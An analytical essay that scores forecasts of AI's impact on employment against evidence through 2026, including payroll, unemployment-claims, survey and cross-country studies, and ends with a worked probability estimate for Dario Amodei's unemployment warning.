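A product can be useful long before it is reliable if its mistakes are easy to check for. A spell-checker makes many mistakes, but the writer can reject each one at a glance. Even when errors could do serious harm, a product can be used early if a professional stays responsible. In the 2000s, for example, mammogram software spread through US clinics while radiologists still looked at every scan.

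These conditions come mainly from one technology, so they are only a reasonable guess. Driverless trucks provide a small test of them. Kodiak removed the person from the cab on quiet private roads, while Aurora, which drove on public motorways, kept an observer aboard on most trips.

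## Testing present forecasts of AI and jobs against this record

Since 2023, most new forecasts about AI and jobs have concerned office work, because language models can write, program and answer customers. The best known are these:

- In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies.
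- In January 2025 the World Economic Forum forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced by 2030.
- In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported.
- Between October 2025 and February 2026 economists, AI experts and trained forecasters gave dated numbers for the US economy, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

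Like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, the Goldman Sachs and IMF figures can't be scored, because they have no date and an exposed job need not disappear. IMF economists thought that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from AI. The Forum's totals have a date but, like its earlier ones, they are gross job gains and losses from many causes, which no statistical agency counts. Researchers could compare its forecast net gain of 78 million jobs with employment data, but they would learn little about AI.

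Amodei's warning is easier to test because it includes a number and a latest date, May 2030. But it gives no probability, and because it says only that the rise "could" happen, a miss wouldn't prove it wrong. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The early end of Amodei's range has therefore passed without the predicted rise, and about three and a half years remain.

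Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the other 10 percent full time and become ten times as productive. But employment would then hold steady only if customers bought ten times as much of the product. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which would give demand less time to grow. In June he was again warning of lasting job losses.

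His own head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees about the near term. In July 2026 McCrory forecast that AI would cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The unemployment rate had been 4.2 percent in June. McCrory will have been right if it is still near 4 percent in mid-2027, but if it has jumped, people will argue about whether AI was the cause.

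### What economists and trained forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. It described several scenarios for 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers, works at the level of a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that do household and factory tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They gave 47 percent to a moderate scenario in which, among other things, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days.

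The institute also asked what the economy would look like if the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median economist's answers, as listed by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

| US indicator | 2025 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

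Even in a world with AI far beyond today's, the median economist expected 6 percent unemployment, four points below the bottom of Amodei's range. But half of them expected a higher rate, and they were very unsure of the details, with 80 percent ranges for labour force participation in 2050 that ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

The economists expected AI to affect labor force participation more than unemployment. They expected participation to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050 and attributed about half of that fall, or 3.8 percentage points, to AI. Each point is about 2.76 million people, so AI's share comes to roughly 10 million jobs.

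These forecasts are the easiest of the group to score. But the conditional ones can be scored only if the rapid scenario happens, and that scenario requires advances in both software and robots. Software could meet its part by 2030 while robots still can't do laundry reliably. People would then dispute which scenario had come true, much as they dispute whether remotely assisted taxis count as driverless.

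The 14 percent may also be out of date. The survey closed in February 2026, before AI helped to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and economists might well give a higher figure today. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so a higher figure would not necessarily change the economic forecasts much. Several economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

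### Young workers in payroll records

The most discussed test of generative AI exposure scores uses pay records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first published in August 2025. They used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, on firms that were continuous customers from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by a score for how much of the work a language model could speed up, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

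They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The ratio of the two is

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were largest in occupations where people who use Claude tend to hand it whole tasks.

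About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the comparison group. There are now more young home health aides, for instance. If an ageing population needs more of them, the gap widens even with no loss of office jobs.

The headline figure rose from 13 to 16 to 19 percent in successive versions, but the first two numbers measure something different from the third. They came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm in the same month, so anything affecting the whole firm cancels out. The 19 percent is the simple ratio above, and by that measure the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025. The gap grew by 15 points in the first 32 months and by 4 points in the next 11, which is about the same pace or slightly slower. AI improved a great deal in that last year, so if it is the main cause, employers must be responding slowly to what it can do.

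In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note sometimes described as a revision of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 in the within-firm comparison. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This weakens the simple explanation that young workers lost out because ChatGPT arrived. It also makes an AI effect after 2024 more believable, since few employers could have reorganised their hiring within months of ChatGPT's release.

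The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, has further weak points, most of which it lists itself. The gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for how much education each occupation needs, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and many were filled in from other months. The paper also reports that improving the data left the simple pattern intact but made the within-firm estimates more sensitive to technical choices. It presents the results as descriptive facts, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

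### Benefit claims in California

A fall in payroll counts can come from layoffs or from reduced hiring. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) looked at layoffs alone in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. People who claim unemployment benefits in California choose their last occupation from a list. The researchers matched those occupations to two exposure scores, one based on what language models could do and the other on what people use Claude to do. They classified the top quarter of scores as high exposure.

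They found no statewide surge in claims through May 2026. High-exposure occupations produced 27.8 percent of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023 to 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. But claims rose in some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees who had worked in high-exposure occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from high-exposure occupations also rose by over 50 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed higher there than in the rest of the state.

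AI doesn't explain the early changes in claims well. Claims peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and then fell while AI improved. Hyman and colleagues reply that the pandemic can't easily explain why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026. That is reasonable, but claims in those years were only about a quarter above their starting level, and they vary with the season.

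One test of whether the tracker would detect AI layoffs used six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" job cuts. Benefit claims from their workers ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped the week they happened, mostly among workers with high AI exposure. About 58 percent of the people affected claimed benefits within ten weeks. The test shows that benefit records capture large layoffs in exposed occupations, but not that AI caused them, because that explanation came from the employers.

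### Studies that find little effect

In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole US workforce and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. They also measured change in the mix of jobs with a dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use. Fortune (2026) reported that an update in early 2026 again found mostly "stability".

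This does not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in ADP's sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. An 11 percent fall among some of them is less than 1 percent of all jobs, which would barely move an index for the whole workforce.

In March 2026 Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory published a measure that draws on how people use Claude, in an attempt to improve on scores that estimate what AI could do. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and mechanics, have jobs in which AI does effectively none of the tasks, according to Digital Applied (2026). By July McCrory still found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers, although hiring of young people in those jobs had weakened. Measuring actual use avoids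 some guesswork, but Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs, and Anthropic has a stake in the findings.

The best evidence on individual workplaces comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked two surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes for people and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for those that did not. The surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. The effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the margin of error ruled out effects above 1 percent.

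A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* gives a looser limit of 2 percent two years after adoption, and also finds no effect on early-career jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) reports that by March 2026 most Danish employers in exposed occupations had chatbot projects and workers had new AI-related tasks, but pay and hours had still not changed measurably. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's agents, so the Danish results are better evidence about slow adjustment than about what current systems will do.

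### Autumn 2026 results and where they clash

New graduates look for work in summer, so a fall in entry-level hiring should be easiest to see then. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They compared them with graduates of the same age in earlier summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but this broader measure did not rise significantly over time either.

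Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. Contract terminations fell too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

The American and French results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a junior programming job and becomes a hospital administrator counts as a loss in the payroll study and as employed in the household survey. The same graduate doesn't appear in California's claims data, because people who haven't worked long enough can't claim. Existing workers may also find it harder to change jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that job-finding and job-switching rates had fallen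 more for highly exposed workers than for others.

The cause remains in dispute even after allowing for differences in what the studies measure. The Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Companies may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. The New York Fed also favoured remote work over AI in its analysis. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily an occupation can be done from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their gap after allowing for remote work. No study of this kind can separate the two explanations cleanly, because many jobs that can be done from home are also ones a chatbot can help with.

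Other data fit neither side well. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports rising unemployment among young workers both with and without degrees, though those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews a study that used the national household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI.

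The exposure scores add uncertainty. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes a working paper which found that ratings of how exposed tasks are to AI vary substantially with the language model used to produce them. The main score in the payroll study comes partly from GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with other scores, so this is a smaller problem for their study than for one that relies on a single score.

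Surveys can ask workers directly instead of relying on exposure scores. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. Three percent is fewer than 40 respondents. People also can't know why a company did not hire them, so such a survey would miss reduced hiring, the effect with the best evidence.

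By mid-2026, there was strong evidence against economy-wide job loss and fairly good evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. How much of that decline is due to AI remains unclear. So far, the exposure scores of the 2020s have performed much like the automation risk estimates of the 2010s, which roughly identified the occupations that would do worse but greatly overstated how many jobs would be lost.

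### Will the old record repeat itself?

Driverless taxis spread slowly partly because each one is a physical car that needs a depot, a permit and a mapped city, whereas a company can give an AI agent to ten thousand employees in a day. By one measure that Hyman and colleagues cite, business use of AI rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to over 50 percent by February 2026, while Waymo still has fewer than 5,000 cars.

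Some forecasts have also been too late. AI researchers expected AI to produce publishable mathematics decades later than it did. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies did promise driverless cars years too early, but Ford's missed 2021 target is not a good reason to discount every AI forecast.

Office work also mostly lacks the features that made the gap so long for cars. Many errors in a draft or a spreadsheet do little harm, and an employee can check the result before anyone relies on it. An employer can therefore use a system that is right 90 percent of the time, although that accuracy would be far too low for driving.

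That last point also supports the opposite view, since the person who checks the draft still has a job. In his July essay, which Lichtenberg summarises, McCrory reports that no occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude. He also reports that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. People with more expertise get better results and recover better when the AI makes a mistake, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI simply replaced them.

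Many entry-level jobs involve simpler work, though, and employers might accept somewhat worse results from AI at a fraction of the cost. One experienced employee may also be able to check AI output that replaces the work of several beginners.

In the older record, capabilities arrived later than enthusiasts expected, but that pattern no longer holds for software. The record also shows that even real capability removes far fewer jobs than exposure scores suggest, and this has held in every test through the summer of 2026. It might fail if AI comes to do nearly all of an occupation's tasks, as earlier automation did with switchboard operators, or if change comes too fast for demand and workers to adjust. The older data don't cover either case on a large scale.

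### Amodei's warning as a question

A resolvable version of the unemployment half of the warning might read: *Will the official US unemployment rate reach 10.0 percent in any month up to May 2030, with a larger rise since May 2025 among people from the most AI-exposed quarter of occupations than among those from the least exposed quarter?*

The second condition is a rough test of whether AI is the cause. Ordinary recessions usually hit builders and restaurant staff harder than office workers, so a larger rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI would suggest that AI is responsible, but not prove it. The test also leaves out new graduates, who have no previous occupation.

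Since monthly records began in 1948, US unemployment has reached 10 percent three times, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. That period contains about 22 stretches of three and a half years, so the base rate for 10 percent unemployment from any cause is about 3 in 22, or 14 percent, per stretch. All three episodes came from a recession or the pandemic, and none from technology. For 10 percent unemployment caused by technology, Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a rate of (0 + 1) / (22 + 2), or about 4 percent.

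The other way to reach an estimate is to split the event into steps. The probabilities here are illustrative.

1. **Capability, 0.6.** By the end of 2028, AI can do most of the work of a typical entry-level office job to the employer's standard, without a person checking each result. Recent progress argues for a high number, but the continuing need for human oversight argues for a lower one.
2. **Adoption, 0.3.** If so, most large employers use it that way by the end of 2029. Chatbots spread quickly, but Danish workplaces adopted them without changing anyone's hours, and handing over whole jobs is a bigger step.
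3. **Net job loss, 0.15.** If both happen, unemployment meets the test by May 2030. New jobs, extra demand and people leaving the labour force would all work against it.

Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.027

or a little under 3 percent. The next table changes one step at a time.

| Step | Low value and answer | Central value | High value and answer | Answer if the step were certain |
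|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.3 → 1.4% | 0.6 | 0.9 → 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Adoption | 0.1 → 0.9% | 0.3 | 0.6 → 5.4% | 9% |
| Net job loss | 0.05 → 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.45 → 8.1% | 18% |
| All three | 0.15% | 2.7% | 24% | – |

With these numbers, even being certain that the models will become capable enough would raise the forecast only to 4.5 percent. The forecast depends far more on what happens after they become capable, although most public argument about AI and jobs is about what the models can do.

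The third step has a low value because workers aged 22 to 25 hold a small share of all jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, that would be about 3.7 percent of all jobs, based on their share of ADP's sample, and unemployment would rise from 4 percent to less than 8. So even if the first half of Amodei's warning came true in full, the second half would not follow unless many older workers also lost their jobs, and no such losses have appeared in the payroll data so far. "Entry-level" could include people in their late twenties, which would increase the share of jobs lost.

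The calculation's answer is too low for two reasons. First, the steps are linked, because AI that easily passes the first test would also be easier to adopt and more likely to replace people. Someone who raises one number should usually raise the others, which is why the bottom row of the table matters most. Second, the steps leave out other routes to the same result. For example, employers might cut staff before AI can do the work because they expect that it will. Allowing for both, about 5 percent seems more sensible than 3, and it is close to the 4 percent from the historical count. A reader who thinks AI will soon do nearly everything an office worker does could reasonably reach 20 percent or more.

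The other half of the warning needs a separate question, such as whether employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups will fall to half its November 2022 level by May 2030. It has been falling by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, it would be about 22 percent below its November 2022 level by May 2030 and would not reach half until the 2040s. To reach half by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14 percent a year from now on.

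### Data that would settle it

Several of the sources in this dispute will publish new figures long before 2030.

| Data | Next useful date | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's payroll dashboard | Monthly | Whether the gap spreads to workers over 25 |
| California's claims tracker | Monthly | A statewide rise in high-exposure claims |
| US unemployment rate | Mid-2027, then June 2030 | McCrory's forecast, then Amodei's |
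| National household survey | September 2027 | Unemployment of the next summer's graduates |
| Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude | Mid-2027 | Whether companies have moved from assisting workers to automating tasks |
| US labour force participation | Early 2031 | The economists' forecasts for 2030 |

Amodei told Axios that the shift from assisting workers to automating their tasks could take "as little as a couple of years or less", so the usage figures for mid-2027 will help test his forecast.

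The age pattern may be the most informative of these. If remote work or a weak market for beginners explains the gap, it should stay among the youngest workers and narrow when hiring recovers. If AI is the cause, the gap should spread to older workers as the systems improve, and employers should start laying off more workers as well as hiring fewer. The Stanford dashboard already shows signs of a similar pattern for workers up to 34, though the evidence is much weaker than for those under 26.

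Tests of these forecasts should track labour force participation as closely as unemployment. The US labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026. The unemployment rate fell that month because people left the labour market, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Retirement and lower immigration could account for the smaller labour force. But if AI pushed people out of the labour force, Amodei could be right about the damage to jobs and still be wrong about the unemployment rate.

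The United States does not yet have the most useful data for testing these forecasts. Researchers would need to know which firms use AI for which tasks, and to track hiring, layoffs and pay in those firms and in similar firms that don't use AI. Even that comparison would have problems, because firms that adopt AI early are often growing faster anyway, and a firm may stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI later.
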